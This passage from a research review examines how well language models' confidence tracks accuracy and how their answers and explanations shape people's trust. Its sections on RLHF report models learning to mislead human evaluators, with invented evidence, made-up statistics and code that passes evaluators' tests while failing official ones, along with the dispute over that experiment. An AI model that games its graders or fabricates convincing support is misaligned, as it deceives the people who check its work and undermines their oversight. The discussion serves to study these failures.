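From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the *hard–easy effect*. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. It would then move less than accuracy does, so it would be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

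The five reasoning models did much better on this test than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, although their guesses were hardly more accurate (54.2% versus 52.8%, with 56.8% the best possible score). The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Chat models rounded 91% of their figures to a multiple of five, and reasoning models rounded 61%. But the test suits models that can calculate, and some may have seen the life tables in training, so the reasoning models' advantage may be smaller on questions about isolated facts.

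The data have two gaps. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also discarded 54 replies that did convey some doubt, with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their scoring plan did not cover such replies.

The study's models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer the newest. On Meyer and colleagues' trivia questions, stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash. Both models were right more than 90% of the time, so the test gives little evidence about hard questions. The automatic marking had also rejected seven right answers, for instance because it expected a different form of a name. Marking a confident right answer wrong makes a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers marked wrong,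 so their corrections could only raise the models' measured accuracy.

Longer texts are a harder test. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 biographical claims, each with a confidence figure, and compared them with Wikipedia. Of the 88 claims they could verify or refute this way, five were false. The model was less confident in the false claims, at 83% on average compared with 92% for the true ones, but a reader who saw 83% beside a date of birth would probably not look it up.

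### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Chat software labels which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used these labels to test whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer to a multiple-choice question in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then asked for the model's confidence.

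Across six open models, average confidence in an answer was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference was 16 points with P(True), 18 points with a stated percentage, and 27 points with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". The researchers call this *ownership bias*. They suggest presenting a model's answer to it as if the user had written it, which lowered the ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method.

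The improvement is partly due to the test's design. The researchers asked about all four options of every question in turn, and three of the four are always wrong, so anything that lowers all of an overconfident model's figures will improve its calibration. The results are good evidence that presentation changes confidence, but they don't show that the changed figures separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

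### What post-training does to calibration

In 2022, the evidence suggested that models had usable confidence before post-training and that post-training distorted it. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. The largest models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

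Versions trained on human feedback appeared very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. A higher temperature brings a model's probabilities closer together without changing their order. With two options, for example, it turns a probability of 95% into 76%. The same setting worked on all three tests, which suggests that training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities and left much of the information in them intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that a change of temperature couldn't undo.

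Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 charts of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning as evidence of the same contrast. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirmed it on newer open models. The average ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the post-trained ones when used as chatbots. Most of the increase remained when the researchers removed the chat format, so post-training itself was the main cause. Accuracy rose by about five points, but the token probabilities became a much worse guide to which answers were doubtful.

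According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. Later results are mixed. Michael and colleagues found a slight advantage for stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, stated percentages did far worse than token probabilities, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.61 for the six chat models. This is partly because they asked the models about each answer option separately. A model can then give all four options 90%, whereas the token probabilities of the four must add up to 100%.

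### Why guessing pays

A model's sentences rarely indicate whether its answer is right, even when its probabilities contain that information. This is partly because of how developers score models.

Kalai and colleagues show that some errors arise before any scoring. A base model trained to match its training text will produce false statements even if the text contains none, especially about facts that follow no pattern. For example, a birthday mentioned only once is harder to learn than one mentioned many times. By their estimate, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but the usual tests reward guessing, as explained earlier.

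On such a test, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so it beats an avoidance even when *p* is 1%. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 on average, so it is worth giving. One that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60, so "I don't know" is better. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit at most.

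OpenAI's page about the research compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini was right about 24% of the time when it gave an answer and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. If each wrong answer lost a point, their scores per 100 questions would be −51 and −4. Kalai and colleagues use this comparison to illustrate their case. It shows that two models of nearly equal accuracy can differ almost threefold in how often they give wrong answers, but the models also differ in other ways, so it doesn't show that scoring caused the difference.

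Experiments that change the reward test the incentive argument more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that also rewarded a model for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards for this answer significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Adjusting the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and errors, as the argument predicts, though the main findings come from mathematics problems. *Nature* published a version of the argument about test scores in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

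### Raters' preference for length and assurance

Raters favour confident answers as well as the long, detailed ones described earlier. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey of the causes of model errors, reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. Leng and colleagues (2025), as described by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often scored confident responses higher whether or not they were correct.

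A model trained against such a reward model scores lower whenever it hedges, even when the hedge is justified. It can raise its score by sounding sure, which is much easier than becoming right. This plausibly explains why post-trained models sound so sure. But evidence about what raters and reward models prefer does not show that the resulting model misleads its readers more. Testing that requires training a model on approval and then having people judge its answers.

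### Testing the effect of training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion weights answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other, a general one, came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In the programming task, another 7-billion-weight model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest official tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

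The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students with experience in Python, the programming language. They had three minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more when they were right, and they did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after training. The researchers used 250 questions for each task.

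| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the outputs had become more convincing without becoming right. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used their full three minutes on the reading answers in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540).

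The outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive, in one case including made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read and made fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

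Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and re-ran part of the training. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software cut each passage short before giving it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and in 86% to 88% of examples it was not. The reward models received none of the passage. Without the necessary text, a model can't learn to answer correctly and a reward model can't check its answers, so training can reward only plausible argument. In their re-run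 of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passage again and kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it did not fall as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, though not every feature of the original result.

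In a reply printed with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They say truncation is common in popular training software and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its setup as ordinary practice.

The critics re-ran only the reading task with the general reward, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. The finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models therefore still holds for those outputs, but it is now weak evidence that normal training on human feedback has this effect, at least for reading. The programming result is less affected, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the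 dense code that confused evaluators. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is in practice.

### Whether the model justifies an answer it has already chosen

Models may also sound sure because they go on to support whatever answer they have written, as Steyvers and colleagues conjecture. If so, a model could defend an answer it chose with a probability of 0.46 in the same way as one it chose with a probability of 0.99.

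In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning trace after each sentence, forced the model to answer immediately, and compared the successive answers. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The average combines tasks with very different results. The figures below show how often Qwen3-4B never changed its answer on each task, not counting brief changes that soon reversed.

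| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% |

In mathematics, then, the model usually reached its answer during the reasoning. The multiple-choice results fit an early decision better, but with four options, a first guess can match the final answer by luck. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the later text only justified it, because a check that confirmed the answer would look the same. When Datta and colleagues used a signal from inside the network to stop the model early, it used about 500 fewer tokens and lost less than two points of accuracy. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary for the result, but some of it corrected errors.

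The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured is closer to what Steyvers and colleagues propose, because models gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared in their own reply. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence figures, and Datta and colleagues measured when answers settled. Neither study examined whether the explanation a user reads becomes more one-sided after the model commits to an answer.

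The traces do contain one possible sign of doubt. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed briefly and then changed back about twice per trace. Datta and colleagues treat these reversals as noise, and they may be right. But if some reflect real uncertainty, a user who sees only the final answer cannot tell.

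## Measuring the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its outputs, but they have to ask people for theirs or infer it from behaviour. The method matters because several common measures show how much people rely on a model but not whether the answers they rely on are correct.

### Ways to measure belief in a model

| Measure | What researchers record | What it misses |
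|---|---|---|
| Probability for each answer | A person's estimate that the answer is right | Whether the person would act on it |
| Agreement or switching | How often a person's final answer matches the model's, or changes after seeing it | How sure the person was, and whether the model was right |
| Paid judgement | A stated probability that affects the person's pay | What people believe when they have no reason to take care |
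| Trust scale | Ratings of general statements about the system | Which answers the person believes |

Trust scales are quick to use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item scale of trust in automation on current AI systems and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. A scale like this can compare two designs of a product, but it gives each person one score for the whole system, so someone who believes every answer could score the same as someone who believes only the right ones.

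Agreement and switching measure how people respond to individual answers. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed, and they point out that neither shows whether people were right to rely on the model. Suppose Ada and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see the model's answers and may then change their own. Their first answers each differ from the model's on 40 questions. The model is right on 25 of these and the person on 15.

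| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the model is right | 20 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Keeps own answer when the model is wrong | 15 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Total switches | 20 | 20 |
| Final agreement with the model | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers on the 40 disputed questions | 35 | 15 |

Ada and Ben agree with the model equally often and switch equally often, but Ada's judgement is far better. The measures in the top two rows of the table show the difference. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023 as *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*.

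Both measures require people to answer before they see the model's answer, which they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, so this procedure may encourage more independence than usual. The measures also don't distinguish hesitant switches from confident ones.

Asking for a probability avoids that problem, but people may answer carelessly if their pay doesn't depend on it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, used a payment rule that rewards honest estimates. A participant answers a question and states a probability *c* that the answer is right. A computer then draws a random number *X* between 0 and 1. If *X* is below *c*, the participant wins a prize if the answer is right. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize with probability *X*. For someone whose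 real belief is *p*, the chance of winning is

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*²)/2

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. Someone who is 70% sure has a 74.5% chance of winning after reporting 70%, and a 71.4% chance after reporting 95%. Honesty therefore pays, but even a large exaggeration costs only about three percentage points. The rule also depends on participants understanding it, so Sun and colleagues admitted only people who passed a comprehension test.

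### Two measures worked on ten answers

With a probability for each answer, researchers can measure people's calibration and discrimination the same way as a model's. They can measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE) from the previous section.

The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures discrimination and is the same quantity as the AUROC used earlier, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect score. The curve shows, for every possible confidence threshold, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. An equivalent method is to pair every right answer with every wrong one:

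AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a model gives ten answers and five are right. The table shows the confidence that the model and a group of readers assign to all ten.

| Whose confidence | Level | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Model | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| People | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| People | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

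The model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 0.8 and on 20% of those to which it gives 0.3. People are right to believe only half the answers at either level. The calibration errors are

model: 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.2| = 0.05

people: 0.8 × |0.9 − 0.5| + 0.2 × |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.36

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs.

| | Right answer has higher confidence | Tie | Wrong answer has higher confidence | AUC |
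|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 8 | 1 | (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80 |
| People | 4 | 17 | 4 | (4 + 8.5) ÷ 25 = 0.50 |

ECE and AUC can change independently. If a warning led people to lower every estimate by 0.36, their confidence levels would become 0.54 and 0.34, and their ECE would fall from 0.36 to about 0.06, almost as low as the model's. Their AUC would still be 0.50, because the ranking of the answers by confidence would be the same.

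ECE ignores the direction of an error, so confidence that is 20 points too low counts the same as confidence that is 20 points too high. AUC depends on how researchers treat ties, which are common because people often give round numbers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as zero, which would reduce the model's AUC here to 0.64 and people's to 0.16. But they also describe 0.5 as chance, which is true only if ties count as half.

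Both measures also need enough answers. A person who judges 40 answers may have only four or five in each confidence group, so one lucky guess can change a group's accuracy by 20 points or more. AUC can't be calculated without at least one right and one wrong answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people took a short test and rated their confidence in their own answers. In the group that worked without AI, 64 of 146 people got everything right or everything wrong, so they had no AUC.

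The gap is harder to measure when the model is accurate. If a model is right 97% of the time, about 30% of people who each judge 40 of its answers will see no errors (0.97⁴⁰). Researchers therefore have a good reason to include more wrong answers than a user would normally see, but doing so creates another problem.

### The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues

Steyvers and colleagues used both measures to compare people's confidence with that of three models. For GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, they chose 350 multiple-choice questions per model, 35 from each of ten subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions that range from high-school to professional level. For GPT-4o mini, which they call GPT-4o, they chose 336 short-answer trivia questions. They measured the models' confidence with token probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and P(True) for the trivia.

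The researchers recruited participants online, all native English speakers in the United States, and paid them a fixed fee. Each participant judged 40 answers from one model, using the procedure described earlier. For multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves. The researchers left this step out for trivia questions because it might have tempted people to look up the answers.

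Experiment 1, with 122 participants, used the models' default explanations. Experiment 2, which the next section covers, varied their wording and length.

| Model and questions | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

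People were worse than the models on both measures in all three cases. Given one right and one wrong answer, a typical participant would rate the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The models' own confidence would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

The calibration results are less uniform. With multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was at least about twice the model's, mostly because they gave high estimates to answers that were often wrong. With trivia, the gap was only 0.024, but the model was somewhat underconfident, whereas people tended to be overconfident. A separate score that counts only overconfidence was 0.084 for people and 0.008 for the model.

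Steyvers and colleagues calculated AUC for each participant and averaged the results, but pooled participants' answers to calculate ECE because each person had given too few. The human ECE therefore describes the group and could hide large differences between individuals.

People who thought they knew a subject did not judge the answers noticeably better. At the end, participants who had seen multiple-choice questions estimated how well they would do on similar ones in each subject. The researchers compared those who expected to get more than half right with those who expected less. For GPT-3.5, the more confident group had an AUC of 0.600 and an ECE of 0.289, while the less confident group had an AUC of 0.579 and an ECE of 0.292. The researchers found no evidence of a real difference, and the results for PaLM 2 were similar.

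This null result is based on people's estimates of their own knowledge, which was not tested. They typically estimated it at only 30% to 45%, depending on the subject. A chemist might still recognise a wrong answer about chemistry.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that answers with low, medium and high model confidence were about equally common, although GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had too few answers in the lowest range to fill it. This gave participants plenty of wrong answers to detect, but it also meant that the models were less accurate on the selected questions than on the full sets.

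Someone who had learned each model's accuracy on the full set and gave that figure for every answer would be perfectly calibrated on that set but would look overconfident in the experiment.

| Model | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, questions used | This person's ECE | Participants' ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trivia | 85% | 63% | 0.22 | 0.165 |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 63% | 55% | 0.08 | 0.264 |
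| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 51% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.291 |

For trivia, question selection alone could produce a larger error than participants made, so the trivia result is poor evidence that people would overrate the model on a normal mix of questions. For multiple-choice questions, selection explains less than a third of the error with GPT-3.5 and almost none with PaLM 2.

A different mistaken expectation could explain more of the gap. Suppose people use a chatbot mainly for simple questions, find it right 85% of the time, and expect the same on exam questions. Their ECE would be 0.30 with GPT-3.5 and 0.35 with PaLM 2, higher than the participants' ECE. They would be overconfident about the exam answers because of their earlier experience, not because of the explanations.

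The hard–easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in models is a similar reason for caution, because an average level of overconfidence means little without a description of the questions.

The discrimination result is much safer, because a wrong idea of the model's average accuracy can't explain why people had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who assigns 85% confidence to every answer has an AUC of 0.50 on any set of questions, and correcting the figure to 63% would not change that.

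AUC depends on which answers researchers include. Between the full set and the selected questions, the models' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.78 for GPT-4o and from 0.78 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5, and rose from 0.73 to 0.75 for PaLM 2. People's AUC might also change with a normal mix of questions. But the differences between people's and models' AUC ranged from 0.14 to 0.19, at least twice as large as any of these changes.

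Future studies could keep the extra wrong answers and correct for them afterwards. If 70% of a model's answers normally fall in the highest confidence range but only 25% of the answers in an experiment do, researchers can give the high-confidence answers more weight when they calculate ECE. Steyvers and colleagues' data are public, so someone could apply this correction to their results.

### How people judge a model from a few answers

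People may base their expectations of a model on the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how seeing an answer changes these expectations. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

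These participants never saw an answer to the question they were judging, so the experiment measured their forecasts of the model's performance, unlike the one by Steyvers and colleagues. Such forecasts affect which questions people bring to a model, and they are closer to reliability as defined here.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. In the final test, BERT's predictions of whether an estimate would change had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the earlier answer was right. This suggests that people's inferences follow a pattern that depends on the content of the questions. BERT also predicted that people would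 be more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

The models' abilities often did not fit this pattern. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, correctly worked out how much of their extra income people would spend. This raised participants' confidence that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also tracked the positions of players in a puzzle about a football match but failed an almost identical puzzle.

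In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues compared inferences about models with inferences about people. They used high-school chemistry and logic questions and told participants that the answers came from humans or AI systems, without saying which. Participants' estimates matched accuracy better when the answers came from people. Since participants didn't know the source, a general attitude towards AI can't easily explain the difference. More likely, one right answer is a better guide to a person's other answers than to a model's. But the human answers came from only 15 people, and the comparison covered two tasks.

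*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect the same things to be difficult for language models as for humans.

Such expectations can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. If a user gives the first model ten arithmetic problems, it gets them all right. If the same user decides that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it ten problems of each of the three kinds, it gets 20 out of 30 right. The user has more right answers than before, but didn't expect the ten errors in single-variable calculus.

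Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations of eight language models matched the models' performance. Their score can give extra weight to misplaced confidence, as a cautious user would. For someone who uses a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For someone who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

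This is weak support for the idea that larger models are harder to predict. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored within 0.013 of each other. The scores also come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and rely on BERT's predictions to estimate people's beliefs, so a small error in those predictions could change the models' order.

### Whether a model's answers raise confidence more than accuracy

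Sun and colleagues studied how seeing a model's answers affects people's confidence in their own answers, whereas the experiments above measure what people believe about the model. They used a program to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, into yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. A person who doesn't know the answer can still try to reason it out.

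Participants answered ten questions and stated their confidence in each answer, then could revise both. One group received no help, another saw an answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw both the model's answer and its stated confidence. Nobody saw an explanation. The main analysis covers 1,161 people.

| Help | Accuracy, before → after | Confidence, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after |
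|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| Answer and stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

People who saw only a model's answer were 5.6 points more accurate than the group that received no help, and those who also saw the model's confidence were 7.1 points more accurate. But both groups' confidence rose by more than their accuracy, so their overconfidence increased by 4.2 and 7.6 points respectively. Also showing the model's stated confidence made people significantly more overconfident but not significantly more accurate.

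People's overconfidence is partly due to the models' overstated confidence. On the questions used with people, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 94%, but only 68% of its answers were right. Llama 3.1's averaged 85%, with 62% of its answers right. Anyone who took the stated confidence at face value would have become overconfident, however carefully they weighed the advice.

The harm came mainly from the models' less confident answers. Among people who couldn't see the model's confidence, seeing an answer with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% did not improve accuracy, but it raised overconfidence by 13 points. When the stated confidence was above 90%, seeing the answer raised these people's accuracy by about 10 points and also left their overconfidence almost unchanged. Overconfidence rose even more, by 16 points, among people who could see that the model's confidence was 80% to 90%.

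The effects also depended on how sure people were at the start. Among those with below-average confidence in an answer, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. Neither changed much among people who were already confident.

Sun and colleagues report that help from a model more than doubles overconfidence. The increase in points is more reliable than the multiple, which depends on a small starting value. Their main analysis leaves out 203 people who finished the experiment. With those people included, initial confidence exceeded accuracy by little more than one point instead of about four.

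Average overconfidence also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether this improved after they saw the model's answers. People rated their own revised answers, so their confidence reflected both what they thought of the model and what they already believed. The experiment does show that confidence can rise too far even when people read no explanation, and a test of explanations has to take this into account.

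The effect of the extra overconfidence depends on the decision people are making. If they only have to pick yes or no, they benefit from the higher accuracy, and feeling too sure does no harm. If they also decide how much money to stake on the answer, they may stake too much. Sun and colleagues show with a mathematical model that the resulting loss can outweigh the gain from being right more often.

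Results from longer tasks were partly different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices who could use language models for computer-based biology tasks reported higher confidence throughout than a control group. They were also better calibrated, at least when their confidence was above 40%, because they scored higher than the control group at the same level of confidence. When they said they were 100% sure, they averaged about 45%, compared with about 35% for the control group. Access to a model can therefore raise accuracy enough to justify some of the added confidence, but these participants were still overconfident.

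## Testing whether explanations, and longer ones, raise people's confidence

Sun and colleagues found that a model's answer alone can make people overconfident, so an experiment on explanations needs a control group that sees the same answers without explanations.

The experiment also needs both right and wrong answers in each group. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help, and explanations raise the share of the model's answers they accept from 60% to 75%, whether those answers are right or wrong.

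| Model's answers in the experiment | People's accuracy without explanations | People's accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 60% | 75% |
| All wrong | 40% | 25% |
| Half right, half wrong | 50% | 50% |

People behave the same way in all three rows, but explanations appear to help, harm or do nothing, depending on the mix of right and wrong answers. This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's explanations. Explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But people who followed every explanation without thinking would also improve if most of the explanations supported right answers, so we can't tell from overall accuracy whether the volunteers judged the answers better.

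The effect of an explanation's length is harder to test than the effect of having an explanation at all, because a model that writes more usually also gives more reasons and may sound more certain. To test length alone, researchers would show some people a 40-word explanation and others a 120-word one with the same claims, evidence and tone. Each question would need explanations of both lengths. Otherwise, people might do better with the longer explanations only because those questions were easier.

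### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and stated certainty in their second experiment, in which 179 people judged answers from the same three models as in the first. The models explained each answer in nine styles, combining three lengths with three levels of certainty. The prompts told the model to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers set no length limit for long explanations and asked for as few words as possible for short ones. For the shortest versions, they removed the reasoning and left one sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

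| Model | Median words, long | Median words, short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 |

The single sentences had a median length of 9 words. Each participant judged 40 answers and saw each question in only one style. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine styles, so differences between questions can't explain the results.

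The researchers report *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is a difference, divided by their probability if there is none. The researchers treat a factor above 10 as strong evidence of a difference, and one between 1/10 and 1/3 as moderate evidence of no difference.

| Comparison | Result | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" and "somewhat sure" | Higher confidence for "sure" | Over 100 for each model |
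| "Somewhat sure" and "not sure" | Higher confidence for "somewhat sure" | Over 100 for each model |
| Long and short explanations | Higher confidence for long | 25 |
| Short explanation and no reasoning | Higher confidence for short | Over 100 |
| Discrimination with long explanations and with no reasoning | AUC of 0.54 and 0.57 | 0.23 |

People were therefore more confident when they read longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last Bayes factor means the data are about four times as probable if long explanations make no difference to this ability as if they do.

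This evidence is only moderate. Each participant judged about 13 answers at each length, which is few for calculating an AUC. Both AUCs are also lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with default explanations in the first experiment. A likely reason is that the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" regardless of the model's own confidence. These phrases strongly affected people's estimates but were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so they could hide a small benefit from the reasoning.

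The longer explanations also contained more information. One question asks what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the answer is velocity. The long "sure" explanation cites the conservation of momentum and rules out two other options because the carts have different masses. The short one gives the reason that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is false. Momentum is conserved, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who knows some physics could reasonably have more confidence in the longer explanation because its argument is better.

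Varying the stated certainty also changed the content of the explanations, because the "not sure" prompts asked for reasons to doubt the answer. The long "not sure" explanation includes the possibility that the carts might be moving in different directions. The short one ends by giving D as the correct answer, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the researchers had models rewrite the default explanations in a more or less certain tone, which left more of the reasoning unchanged. The pattern of results was the same, so people probably respond to the tone itself as well as to the reasons for doubt.

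### Whether there is a best length

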